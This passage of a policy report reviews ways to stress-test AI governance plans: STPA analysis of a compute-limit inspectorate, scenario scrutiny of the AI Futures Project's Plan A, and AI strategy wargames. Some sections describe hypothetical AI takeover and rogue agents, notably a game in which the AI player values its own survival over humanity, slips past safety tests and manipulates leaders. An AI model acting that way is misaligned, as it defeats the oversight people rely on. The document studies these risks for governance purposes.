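| Parliament | Laws and a budget for the inspectorate | An annual report |
| Ministry | Policy instructions to the chief inspector | Briefings, and complaints from companies |
| Chief inspector | Inspection schedules and stop orders | Chip counts and analysts' estimates |
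| Company | Starting, pausing and stopping the run | Progress of the run |

The map already exposes a gap. After issuing a stop order, the chief inspector receives no feedback on whether the run has stopped.

**Unsafe control actions.** The analysts then consider how each command could cause a hazard. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Thomas, 2013) lists four types of unsafe control action, which the next table applies to the stop order.

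| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives a command that safety requires | A run passes the limit and the chief inspector issues no order |
| A controller gives an unsafe command | The chief inspector stops a lawful run because of a wrong count |
| The command comes too early or too late | The order takes effect after the run has passed the limit |
| The command ends too soon or lasts too long | The chief inspector lifts the order before finding out where the chips have gone |

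**Causes.** Finally, the analysts write scenarios that explain why each unsafe action might occur. An order could come too late because the register is out of date, because the analysts wrongly assume that companies rarely rent extra chips, or because the ministry has pressed the chief inspector not to upset an important investor. Only the last of these causes involves anyone acting improperly.

### A failure in which every part works

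Suppose inspectors count the chips at each site every 90 days. Companies have 60 days to report any chips they add, and a stop order takes effect 14 days after the chief inspector issues it, to give the company time to appeal. Each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Inspectors correctly count 20,000 chips at a site. Analysts calculate that the site can perform at most 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations before the next count, which is below the limit. |
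| 1 | The company rents another 20,000 chips, as the law allows, and starts a run on all 40,000. |
| 61 | The company reports the new chips within the 60 days. The chief inspector issues a stop order the same day. |
| 73 | The run passes 10²⁶ operations. |
| 75 | The order takes effect, and the company obeys it. |

The country failed to enforce its limit even though the inspectors counted correctly, the analysts calculated correctly, the company reported on time and obeyed the order, and the chief inspector acted at once. An FMEA could easily miss this failure because every part worked as designed. The flaw is that the two deadlines together allow 74 days, while 40,000 chips need only 72 days to reach the limit.

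The drafters could shorten the deadlines, but a fixed number of days won't stay safe for long. A company with 80,000 chips would reach the limit in 36 days, and faster chips would shorten the time further. A safer rule would forbid a company from using new chips in a large run until the inspectorate had recorded them. A careful lawyer might have found the same problem without STPA, but STPA requires analysts to consider timing for every command, including those that look harmless.

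### What analysts have found with STPA

Mylius reviewed AI companies' published safety frameworks and found that they mention workshops, expert forecasts and internal discussions as ways to identify hazards, but no systematic method. He then applied System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to a published sketch of a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. He found human and organisational causes of hazards as well as technical faults. Business goals could conflict with safety procedures, the staff responsible for a procedure could lack the authority to enforce it, and nobody might receive confirmation that a safeguard had worked.

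These would all be important findings about a governance plan too. But the sketch was never meant to be exhaustive, so a longer analysis could be expected to add to it, and Mylius accepts that another systematic method might have found the same causes. He also cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of the company's services. Google says they found defects whose early discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That is encouraging evidence for software services, but a new inspectorate has no comparable history of incidents to check the findings against.

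Rismani and colleagues tried STPA on three AI systems: an algorithm under development in the Netherlands to warn doctors of sepsis in premature babies, a Canadian project to set insulin doses automatically, and text-to-image tools that artists use for storyboards. They drew nine control diagrams and used what they learned to write a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems).

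In the sepsis case, an audit of the algorithm alone might find its accuracy acceptable, but a doctor could still make the wrong diagnosis by misreading an alert or trusting it too much. The diagram also changes if the hospital requires doctors to follow the alerts, because the software then controls the doctors in practice, though officially it advises them. Similarly, a computer would control an inspectorate's analysts if they were required to accept its estimate of every training run.

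Another hazard came from missing feedback between the people who compile a dataset and the developers who train a model on it. Across the cases, the researchers found that retraining, updates and new uses could change what a system does faster than people revised its safeguards. PHASE includes a check for this because conventional STPA usually deals with equipment whose capabilities stay fixed. A fixed limit on computing power can go out of date in the same way.

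PHASE does not focus on governance. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) is the closest published case to a government regime. It examines how a Dutch city oversees a program that advises caseworkers on who is eligible for welfare benefits. Eight people from the city administration, ombudsmen's offices and civil society organisations took part in interviews or workshops, and six of them marked up maps of the system, which the researchers used for an STPA.

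The analysis traces a wrong decision from the caseworker up to the courts. The program uses out-of-date data, and a caseworker who relies on it refuses benefits to someone entitled to them. The citizen's complaint goes back to the same caseworker. If the city handles each complaint separately, nobody notices a pattern or asks the developer to correct the program. An ombudsman who investigates may lack the documents needed to check how the program applies the law, and campaigners may lack the evidence to go to court. In its own assessment of the program's effect on fundamental rights, the city gave no error rate and called errors "so marginal that no number can be attached to it".

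The scenarios are hypothetical, and the researchers found no evidence of rights violations in the city's assessment. Still, the study shows that analysts can extend STPA from a piece of software to the offices, complaints procedures and politicians around it. The city's public register of algorithms would not have revealed these hazards on its own.

Nobody appears to have published an FMEA, fault tree or STPA of an AI treaty or of a country's whole system for regulating AI, although a government may have done one privately. Mylius notes that investigators in other fields have used a method closely related to STPA to study the 2008 financial crisis and the Fukushima nuclear disaster. Those investigators already knew what had gone wrong, a considerable advantage over someone reviewing a draft.

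The results also depend on who does the analysis. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that analysts choose which losses count and whom to include in the diagram, and suggest that several people with different backgrounds compare their lists. The analysis can also take a lot of work, since a map with 15 commands gives 60 combinations of command and type to consider, and each may have several causes. Mylius recommends concentrating on the worst losses, which would make sense for a treaty that diplomats expect to finish within months.

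### People adapt and bargain

The main objection to using these methods on governance is that people, unlike components, adapt and bargain. Rarely inspecting a pipe doesn't make it corrode faster, but a company may well hide its chips because inspectors rarely look for them. In an FMEA, the occurrence score would then depend on the detection score. Improving detection could lower both, and the table cannot show this.

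Deliberate evasion also makes fault-tree calculations less reliable. If the five steps failed at random, making one of them perfectly reliable would raise the inspectorate's chance of success from 0.59 to 0.9⁴ = 0.66. Against a company determined to evade the limit, the same improvement might achieve nothing, because the company could exploit one of the other four steps. The minimal cut sets are still useful as a list of routes an evader could take, but the probabilities are much less useful unless somebody has estimated how the company would respond to each safeguard.

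STPA answers the objection better because it models decision-makers. A controller can have conflicting goals, mistaken beliefs and a superior who wants a different result. Mylius's findings about authority and business pressure came from examining these factors. Analysts can also revise the map when they expect people to change their behaviour. This is probably enough to make the exercise worthwhile for a plan that relies on officials following procedures.

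STPA is less helpful with bargaining. Suppose the company tells the ministry that it will build its next data centre abroad unless the notice period for stop orders rises from 14 days to 30. In the worked example, the order would then take effect on day 91, 18 days after the run passed the limit. The threat is more than feedback, but it isn't a command, because the company has no authority over the ministry. Rismani and colleagues list this as a known limitation of STPA, because describing every relationship as control and feedback leaves out much of social influence and joint decision-making. An analyst can add the threat to the map and trace what would follow if the ministry gave in, but can't use STPA to predict whether it would.

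Treaties add a further difficulty because they have no single controller unless the member states create a body with power over them. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) offers prompts for finding how people could lose control of an AI system, and demonstrates them on an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. The paper does not yet fully address systems without a single controller. Analysts could still draw a treaty's control structure, but they would have to decide who, if anyone, can order a powerful member's government to stop its own training run.

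## What does writing a plan out as a detailed scenario test?

Writing a plan out as a detailed scenario can help test whether a government would keep giving the orders the plan requires while rivals threatened it and companies complained. A control diagram shows only who can give orders to whom. The scenario is a story, with dates, actors and reactions, in which people carry out the plan and it works. If the plan works in the story only because a government acts against its own interests, or because a technology arrives at the right moment, the writer has found a weakness.

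Writing a plan out as a detailed scenario, which the forecasting group that wrote Plan A calls scenario scrutiny, tests whether a believable chain of events could lead from the present to the plan's goal. Showing that one could is much weaker than showing that the plan will probably work.

### Asking what happens next

Writers who follow the AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (October 2025) keep asking what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that every actor has already taken the actions that best serve its interests, given its limits and what the others are doing. If the world isn't in equilibrium, some actor has a move available, and the writer must include that move or explain why the actor doesn't make it.

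A scenario for the compute-reporting treaty from the premortem might assume that every part of the treaty works. A company reports a large training run 60 days before the start. The registry's analysts read the report within a week, conclude that the model could help criminals attack power grids, and warn all twelve governments. But the treaty gives nobody the power to stop the run. The company's own government could rush through an emergency law to stop it, but it would be giving up a leading model while developers outside the treaty carried on, and the company could move the run to a country outside the treaty. The drafters can't finish the scenario without adding a power to stop runs and a reason for other states to join. Their premortem missed these gaps because every reason they listed for failure involved some part of the treaty breaking down.

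The AI Futures Project describes six weaknesses that a scenario can expose. The simplest is the "applause light", a proposal that does little more than appeal to values nobody opposes. Someone who calls for democratic, multinational development of advanced AI may discover that they have no details to put in when they try to write its first year. Other proposals rest on a bad analogy. A government might plan to retrain displaced workers because workers found new jobs after earlier waves of automation. But in a scenario where AI does all office work, the writer has to say how many manual jobs remain and how soon automated researchers will build robots to do those too.

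A proposal may also have consequences that nobody has thought through. Many strategies aim to beat China to human-level AI, and the essay quotes the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who asks what the winner would do with a one-year lead. The goal of winning doesn't determine whether the winner would sabotage Chinese projects, sell China the technology, or just enjoy faster growth until China caught up.

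Optimistic assumptions are harder to spot, especially when an actor ignores its incentives for no stated reason. For example, countries that would otherwise be racing will probably look for ways out of a treaty that holds them back. Readers can test for such assumptions by asking questions like "What if a chief executive secretly wants to be a dictator?" The fifth weakness is inconsistency between parts of a plan, which the group found in its own draft.

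The last is missing what matters. The group's example is a law that makes AI developers liable for the harm they cause. In the group's scenario, a US company uses an AI system to speed up its own research fiftyfold without knowing whether the system shares the company's aims, while a Chinese competitor is two months behind. The company may lose control of the system if it continues and will lose its lead if it stops, and the liability law affects neither choice.

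That finding is only as reliable as the scenario behind it. Someone who worries mainly about criminals misusing AI would write a different scenario, in which courts still function and the threat of damages makes companies careful. The group accepts this, and also that a modest policy need not solve the whole problem. It advises writers to test a modest policy by adding it to the future they already expect. If the policy changes nothing there, they should look for a future in which it would matter and ask how much of the story they had to change to get there.

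### One plan in one future, or many plans in several

Scenario planning is an older and better-known practice that can look much the same. Planners describe several futures and consider how a policy would fare in each. A recent example, the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), presents five futures, from "Slow Burn", in which AI progress slows and causes less disruption than expected, to "Take-Off", in which AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and misaligned systems pose severe risks.

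The office built the new edition's futures from six uncertainties, including how capable AI becomes, how widely people use it and how far countries cooperate. The first edition used five uncertainties. The team took two extreme outcomes for each, giving 2⁵ = 32 combinations, and discarded the incoherent ones, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The new edition keeps the same approach. The scenarios include no intervention by the UK government, so that any department can test its own policy against them. The office does not estimate how likely each scenario is.

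A department with a chip-licensing scheme could use these futures to ask whether the scheme would waste money in Slow Burn or come far too late in Take-Off. It would not learn who has to agree to the scheme, in what order, or how a company would respond, because the futures don't include the scheme. Scenario scrutiny is suited to those questions, but it follows the plan through one future at a time, so a plan's owners have good reason to use both methods.

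The AI Futures Project credits Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a US technology-policy group, with having already explored scenarios as a way to red-team AI legislation.

### The story of Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, is the fullest application of the method so far. The group's 2025 forecast, *AI 2027*, ended in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. In its announcement, *AI 2040*, the group describes Plan A as a recommendation rather than a prediction. Hamamoto (2026) reports that Plan A has six authors and runs to 90 pages, and summarises the story year by year in *What Is AI 2040?*, a guide for business readers.

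In 2028, AI is the biggest issue in the US presidential election. In 2029, the new president proposes a joint slowdown to China, which accepts. Owners of large data centres and their suppliers declare what they have bought and sold, and each country sends inspectors to the other. By the end of the year, each is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of its computing power. Meanwhile, companies stop training new models but keep serving customers with existing ones.

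Research restarts in 2030 under four principles. The countries gain time by slowing AI development whenever safety requires it. They make almost all AI research public but keep customers' conversations private. They let companies in many countries catch up with the leaders. They also keep progress reversible, because the world will keep building data centres during the slowdown, and if the deal collapsed, the resumed race would otherwise be faster than the original.

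The proposed way to make progress reversible is "mutually assured compute destruction". Each country builds its new data centres where its rival could easily reach them, so China's are in Canada and America's are in Mongolia. If the deal collapses, the US and Canada move to seize the Chinese centres, and China destroys its own chips rather than lose them. The US would likewise destroy its own chips in Mongolia.

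AI matches the best human experts in every field by 2035, and the countries then hold it at that level while people and AI systems work on making more powerful AI safe. In 2040 the countries resume the advance to superintelligence, which would have arrived in 2030 without the deal.

Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the slowdown doesn't last longer because arms-control agreements tend to lapse, as the last US–Russian nuclear treaty did in 2026. The group also calculates that a country hiding 1.5% of its chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, so the deal has to achieve its purpose before then.

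### What the writing changed

The group's clearest response to a problem it found came while it was still drafting the scenario. The group wanted the US and China to agree to a pause before either had an AI system that outperformed the best human programmers. It then noticed that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology to verify it, and that much of this technology did not exist. So it added a crash programme earlier in the story, called "Operation Warp Speed for Verification" after the US effort to develop Covid vaccines. This also changed which policies the group considered most urgent.

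Writing the scenario was useful here because a list of recommendations could have included both a pause and research on verification without anybody noticing that the research had to come first. But adding a research programme to the story doesn't show that the programme would succeed, so the authors filled in the missing step with a new assumption. Dave Friedman's newsletter essay *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that the project's own assessment lists core verification work as not started or not on track.

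Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's executive director, has since suggested that less depends on the technology. In an interview, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), he said that inspectors could verify a pause today by going to the data centres and checking that the chips were cold. A pause of this kind would be very costly, because idle chips can't serve customers. If he is right, the deal is possible without the crash programme, but the programme would make it affordable.

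Writing out the scenario did not reveal every problem with the order of the plan's steps. Kokotajlo now thinks the US should regulate its own companies first and then ask China to match those regulations, which he calls more plausible and a better strategy. He changed his mind mostly because of other people's feedback.

### How its authors think Plan A could fail

Kokotajlo thinks the most likely failure is that regulators approve an AI system they wrongly believe is safe. He expects the danger to be greatest early in the deal, before scientists and officials have gained experience, and the group wrote a branch of the story in which this happens. His next worry is that the deal breaks down, because the countries might fail to agree on which research is acceptable, or a war over Taiwan might end the inspections. Each country would then suspect the other of racing and start racing itself, and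 they would probably destroy the new data centres. He thinks the world would still be no worse off than if it had never made the deal, since researchers would have learned more about safety by then.

The authors also estimated how their plan compares with others a US president might choose. Hamamoto reports the figures from a supplement by Eli Lifland, one of the six authors. The first two columns of percentages are Lifland's estimates, assuming the US attempts the plan from early 2029. The last column gives the range among five of the authors.

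| Plan | What the US does | Chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI | Chance of a great future | Chance that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Agrees a verified slowdown with China | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B | Sabotages China's AI projects to gain time | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+ | Slows its own companies through regulation | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C | Lets the leading company spend part of its lead on safety | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
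| D | Races at close to full speed | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

Lifland says he is very unsure of the precise numbers but confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D. Other figures differ somewhat. 80,000 Hours gives the authors' estimate for Plan A "or something like it" as 5–20%, and Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe under the plan at roughly 15%, while Lifland's figures imply a 28% risk of takeover. Kokotajlo has already changed his estimate of the chance that policymakers adopt the plan, and has discussed why with Lawfare, a publication on law and national security.

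Friedman also reports that the authors' analysis gives a roughly 48% chance that the agreement collapses or becomes seriously impaired within ten years, which is about how long Plan A needs the agreement to last. On that estimate, even after both countries had signed, the agreement would be only slightly more likely than not to survive without serious impairment, as it does in the scenario.

The group also examined the rival plans less thoroughly. It wrote only short scenarios for them, and one author said in the AI Futures Project's online discussion that these were less detailed and ended ambiguously. In the scenarios for Plans B, C and D, negotiations with China fail because the US refuses to let China verify American compliance. The US allows verification in Plan A, so some of that plan's advantage comes from a choice the authors made for the US. They also wrote scenarios for Plan S,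 a complete halt to more capable AI, and said in the same discussion that it "might even be better than Plan A".

### How a detailed story can mislead

A scenario has to follow one path. As the AI Futures Project admits, an author can't easily write that the government takes over the AI companies "with 38% probability", and readers can't tell which details matter to the argument and which are only there to fill out the story. Readers of Plan A also have trouble separating its advice from its forecast, a complaint by the researcher Richard Ngo that Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* discusses. Kokotajlo agrees that the group could have been clearer. He says everything outside the main recommendations is a prediction of what would follow from them, but some details don't fit neatly into either category. In the story, for instance, the US shares its AI wealth with foreigners but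 gives them less than it gives Americans. The group expects that outcome but would prefer a more equal one.

The group also warns that writers may become more confident because they have been concrete, while remaining confused about the parts they skipped. They may also think their story more probable than it is, because people judge an event more likely when they can easily imagine it, an effect psychologists call the simulation heuristic. Every extra detail makes a story easier to picture but less likely to come true exactly as written. The group considers anchoring on one scenario perhaps the biggest risk, and recommends outside reviewers, several scenarios with different starting points, and policies that would also work in other futures.

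In the password experiment, imagining failure lowered the students' confidence but imagining success did not, which gives some reason to take these warnings seriously. The comparison is loose, because imagining success for a few minutes is far less demanding than writing 90 pages about it. Still, a team that writes only a success story should not count on it to correct overconfidence. The AI Futures Project supports its method with examples, which it calls oversimplified, rather than with an experiment.

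### Can a stress test assume the politics?

Friedman's main objection is that a scenario meant to stress-test a policy can't assume the political change the policy depends on. He argues that the US and China may both fear uncontrolled AI and still find no deal that both prefer to having none. Plan A attracts China by giving it access to algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions the US would be least likely to make. A deal that kept the US far ahead would look like containment to China. Inspectors can check whether a country is keeping its promises, but they can't give it a reason to continue as leaders and technology change.

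He also thinks the story gives each government the other's strengths. The US suddenly directs private companies as China can, even though Congress, the courts and the states have their own powers, while China becomes as open to auditors as the US. He doubts that mutually assured compute destruction would keep the peace, because a country might be tempted to seize valuable, deliberately exposed data centres first or might destroy them in a false alarm. And the story treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient places to build, when both would have their own demands.

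The authors' partial answer is that a serious proposal should at least come with a plausible success story, though they never claimed that such a story is enough to justify a policy. They compare it to the blueprint a builder submits with a bid. The client may still reject a bid that includes a blueprint, but has good reason to turn away a builder who can't supply one. Alexander similarly calls Plan A a floor against which voters can measure politicians' proposals. He acknowledges that the story assumes America is wise "by narrative fiat", while every other country follows its incentives.

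This defence works for the president's first decision. Any advice to a government assumes that the government might take it, and examining what a plan would achieve requires imagining that someone tries it. The defence works less well for the decade that follows, because the slowdown has to survive the presidential elections of 2032 and 2036. In the group's own tabletop exercises, a new administration has abandoned a slowdown of this kind. The method also requires the writer to check whether Congress and the AI companies would follow their own incentives. The group made America choose well throughout, and so left out that check for the country whose cooperation it most needs.

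The authors argue for China's agreement instead of assuming it. They reason that an enforced tie would suit China because it is behind, and that its leaders share the fear of losing control. Friedman replies that those leaders might understand the danger perfectly well and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to stronger AI subject to foreign inspection. The scenario can't settle this disagreement, but it makes the disputed premise easy to find.

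Friedman would begin with narrower steps, such as crisis hotlines, shared tests for particular catastrophic capabilities and limited inspections of civilian data centres, and treat Plan A as a distant possible endpoint. He doesn't write out how these steps would slow AI development or by when, so readers can't compare his route with Plan A event by event.

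## What have wargames of AI strategy found?

In a tabletop exercise, a discussion-based wargame, a different person plays each government or company. Players can refuse to cooperate, whereas a scenario writer can have a rival cooperate just to make the story work. Games are therefore a natural way to examine bargaining and political pressure, which analysts struggle to capture with engineering methods.

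Researchers have run wargames of AI races and crises dozens of times, and players have found many plausible ways for cooperation to break down. But the games provide little evidence about particular AI transition plans, because hardly any gave players a plan to carry out.

### How a tabletop exercise runs

Wargames range from decision games, in which players spend an hour or two answering questions about a situation, to full-scale wargames, which can last more than a week and take a year to prepare (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024, *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*). Tabletop exercises fall between the two.

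Suppose the drafters of the compute-reporting treaty want to test it in a wargame. They recruit people to play the government of a member state, an allied government, an AI company based in the allied country, and the registry. Each player gets a sheet with goals, resources and some information the others don't have. The company's player learns, for example, that investors will leave unless the company trains a larger model this year.

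The facilitator describes the opening situation and the players negotiate. Each player then writes down a move without seeing the others'. The company starts an unreported training run, while the first government spies on data centres in allied countries. The facilitator reads all the moves and works out what happens, perhaps by rolling a die and letting the spies find the run on a 5 or 6. If they find it, only the government that sent them learns of it. On the next turn, that player has to decide whether to accuse an ally, the question the drafters' premortem couldn't settle.

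In a small exercise, one facilitator can judge every outcome. Larger games may have a "white cell", a group whose only job is to judge, and some organisers use tables that compare the resources each side commits. The choice of rule can matter as much as anything the players do. If spies roll a die each turn to find a company's secret training run and succeed on a 5 or 6, the company has a (2/3)⁴ ≈ 20% chance of hiding the run for four turns. If they need a 6, the chance is (5/6)⁴ ≈ 48%. Organisers usually have to choose the rule without knowing how often real spies would succeed. A facilitator can also protect a plan by overruling an awkward move. After Millennium Challenge 2002, a US military exercise, the commander of the opposing side complained that this had happened.

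In the debrief, the players reveal their secret moves and explain them. A player who said nothing about the ally's run may have feared for the alliance, misread the treaty or forgotten that an accusation was possible. The drafters would need to know which, because clearer text would help a player who misread the treaty but not one who feared for the alliance.

### Intelligence Rising

The largest published set of results probably comes from Intelligence Rising, a game designed by researchers at Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State University. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk says on its *Intelligence Rising* page that one aim of the game is to let decision-makers "stress-test their assumptions". Gruetzemacher and colleagues report on 43 games that three facilitators ran between September 2020 and July 2024. The games took almost 200 hours in total, or four to five hours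 each.

The game usually has eight to twelve players, who form four teams. Two teams play the US and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn represents two years. A team chooses up to two policy actions of any kind and divides its research effort among the technologies on a chart with four levels. It can keep these choices secret. The facilitator tracks each team's budget and its military, cyber and diplomatic power.

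"Radically transformative AI" is at the top of the chart and would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team deploys such a system, a dice roll helps decide whether it is safe. Several teams often reach this point on the same turn, and if any of their systems is unsafe, the story ends badly.

In most games, companies ended up racing each other. The players running the companies urged governments to take AI safety seriously, but put most of their own research effort into more powerful systems and left safety until late. In almost every game, the facilitator offered the team about to deploy radically transformative AI the option to wait, but no team delayed because of an imminent safety concern.

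Governments tended to respond to earlier problems rather than current ones. Some were still working on misinformation and data rules while companies were automating jobs on a large scale or approaching the top of the chart. Teams also regularly stole one another's models and research secrets, so a team that had led for most of the game could lose its lead on the last turn.

In quite a few games, the side that had fallen behind attacked the leader to stop it from deploying its system. Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced chips used for AI, was another cause of conflict. In about a third of the more recent games, China seized Taiwan's chip factories by force. Western companies then progressed more slowly but did not stop.

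Players rarely agreed to slow AI development or carry it out jointly. When they did, the facilitator could ask each party in secret whether it was keeping the agreement, and usually at least one was not. Outcomes were best when players recognised the danger early, built trust over several turns and agreed on rigorous verification. Even then, the facilitator typically rolled dice to decide whether the technology was safe.

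These games made the facilitators more worried that an AI race could lead directly to war. They also came to think that a successful agreement has to guarantee that each side can keep its own form of government, whoever builds the technology first. Otherwise the losing side may see the winner's system as a threat to its existence and attack. The facilitators don't claim to know how to make such a guarantee believable, since the winner could break its promise. A plan in which rival powers advance together may rely on that promise without mentioning it, so it is useful to ask how the plan would make the promise believable.

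Some of the results come from the rules, however. The facilitators, who also wrote the analysis, designed the game so that companies would race ahead and cause problems for governments unless the governments acted early. The governments' slowness was therefore partly a product of the design. The facilitators also observed that nationalising an AI company was easier in China than in the US, but the rules made the US team pass extra checks, representing opposition in Congress and court challenges, to attempt it. Both assumptions are reasonable, but playing the game can't confirm them.

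The players' failure to delay is better evidence, because they made that choice themselves and many of them knew a lot about AI risk. In at least 25 of the 43 games, more than half the players were working in AI development or governance or training to do so. Still, a player who deploys an unsafe system loses only a game, and a team that waits may give up its chance to win. The facilitators also filled in record forms for only 17 games, so much of the analysis depends on memory.

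### RAND's Day After exercises

In RAND's exercises, officials and analysts face a sudden crisis instead of a long race. RAND had already used this format, called "The Day After", to study nuclear proliferation. RAND also ran a version about information warfare between the US and Iran six times in 1995, according to its *Strategic Information Warfare*. The current series is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a disputed term that often means AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a human.

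*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs with 50 players in total. Seventeen were current or former US government officials, and the others were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The players acted as members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the president on security. The facilitator played the National Security Advisor and chaired the meeting. Each run took two hours and required no preparation.

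In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. The players discuss options and recommend a response to the president. In the second turn, set a week later, they learn that AI agents acting without human control carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and have begun to take over factories.

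The players' advice depended mostly on whom they blamed. They regarded an attack by China as an act of war and wanted to mobilise around Taiwan before China could move. They wanted a broad coalition that included China if terrorists were responsible, and to work with China at once to shut down networks if the cause was rogue AI. The US could hardly prepare for war with China while seeking its close cooperation, so the players looked for steps that would help no matter who was responsible, such as isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised.

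That result matters for any plan that relies on a serious AI incident to bring governments together. The incident may happen as expected, but officials may not be able to tell that AI caused it, and they could first confront the country whose help the plan requires. In the exercise, the organisers told the players the cause after a week, but a real government might have to wait much longer to find out.

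The players also found that they lacked the means to carry out some of their decisions. In every run they wanted to switch off vulnerable machines and infrastructure, but doubted that the government could do this or even knew which machines to choose. Players in one run pointed out that the AI agents would probably have compromised the telephone and computer networks needed to coordinate a response. Players in two runs discussed whether to ask the public to destroy dangerous machines, but did not agree.

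Another scenario in the series bears more directly on the choice between racing and making a deal. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs in which US intelligence reports that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. A leading American company then claims to have reached AGI and asks for government support.

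Players more worried about falling behind China wanted to hinder its progress or speed up America's, while those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the US lead to reach an understanding with China. A plan such as Plan A, which requires a US president to make that trade, could therefore succeed or fail at the first meeting depending on who attends. The players also had trouble judging whether the technical claims were true and whether being first would bring a lasting advantage.

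*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest of these sets, which had 119 participants in ten exercises. The participants responded to the accidental release of a virus designed with AI, while states and other groups raced to acquire similar weapons. They gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning, but disagreed about whether governments should restrict AI models or concentrate on the people likely to misuse them.

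*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., July 2026) reports on three similar exercises, one each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed them with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. In each country, fifteen to twenty senior officials played cabinet members. In the first turn, criminals use FlowGPT, a fictional AI model funded by the players' own government, to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. In the second, a competitor releases an equally capable model that has few safeguards and that anyone can download and run.

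The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They also had to rely on the developer's account of the risks, and acting against the company meant admitting that the government had backed a dangerous product. Many of the powers they might have used against FlowGPT's developer became useless in the second turn, because no single company controlled access to the new model. A plan that regulates AI mainly through a few large developers needs to cover that situation.

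### The AI Futures Project's exercise

The AI Futures Project, which wrote Plan A, runs a game in which a player acts as the AI. Steven Adler's *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes a session with about a dozen players, whose other roles included the US president, his chief of staff and the whole AI safety community. Each 30-minute round covered a few months, and AI improved at the pace forecast in *AI 2027* regardless of what the players did.

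Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, played the AI and rolled dice to determine its values. The AI he rolled would choose its own survival over the good of humanity when the two conflicted. He acknowledges that a superintelligence would probably plan better than he could, so the game may be too easy for the humans. A facilitator can also make it too hard for them by giving the AI abilities that real systems will not have.

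Two other sessions differed in which government was worried about AI. In one, modelled on something close to Plan A, the US government was far more worried and more competent than the players expected it to be in reality. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. The AIs won easily in the other session, where the worried and competent government was China's, which would accept neither the risk of extinction nor American dominance.

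A player in both games attributed the difference to what each government could do without a deal. If China rejects an American proposal, the US can return to a race it expects to win, though at some risk that AI takes over. China therefore has reason to accept almost any deal that gives it a share of the benefits. In the game with a worried US, even economic partners such as Brazil would not support China's counterproposal, because they were afraid to oppose the US. But if China proposes the deal and US leaders aren't worried about an AI takeover, they have little reason to give up their lead.

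This result gives some support to Plan A's assumption that the US has to lead. But Daniel Kokotajlo thinks China played too timidly. Though he agrees its position was difficult, he would like to repeat the game with China pressing for a deal from the beginning. The game started about nine months before superintelligence, so China had very little time to recover from a slow start, and one cautious player might account for much of the result.

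The game with a worried China also produced more specific warnings. The US companies' safety tests missed the AI's desire for power because they looked mainly for flagrant misbehaviour, which this AI would have avoided anyway. This technical red-teaming therefore failed to trigger the response that human players were counting on. The AI also gained influence by advising leaders and exploiting their quarrels, although the same player was unsure that real systems would be as persuasive.

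At one point in the game, missile strikes destroyed many of the world's data centres. This made Taiwan more important, because its monthly output of new chips was now larger relative to the world's remaining computing power. For example, if the world has 100 units of computing power and Taiwan adds 3 a month, its monthly output equals 3% of the total. If strikes destroy 80 units, the same output equals 15% of the remaining 20. Plan A threatens to destroy data centres if its deal collapses, so it would need to account for the possibility that this threat makes a war over Taiwan more likely.

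### Exploring a situation and testing a plan

Gruetzemacher and colleagues cite the wargaming researcher E. M. Bartels, who classifies games by purpose. Organisers can use a game to learn how experts think a problem works, to compare decisions under different conditions, to look for new options, or to judge players' actions against a standard. They can do any of these without a finished plan.

To test a stated plan, the organisers need to give the players its terms. Some players then try to carry it out while others try to defeat it. The organisers should also decide beforehand what counts as failure. For the compute-reporting treaty, failure might be a large training run that finishes before the registry learns of it.

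The table applies this distinction to the games above. It counts only the runs described here, though RAND alone has run hundreds of simulations, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games*.

| Game | Runs | What the players faced | Test of a stated plan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | 43 | A race between two states and two companies | No |
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | A cyberattack by uncontrolled AI agents | No |
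| Two Moonshots | 6 | A Chinese AGI programme and an American claim of success | No |
| Viral Uplift | 10 | A pandemic caused by a virus designed with AI | No |
| European exercises | 3 | Criminal use of a state-backed AI model | No |
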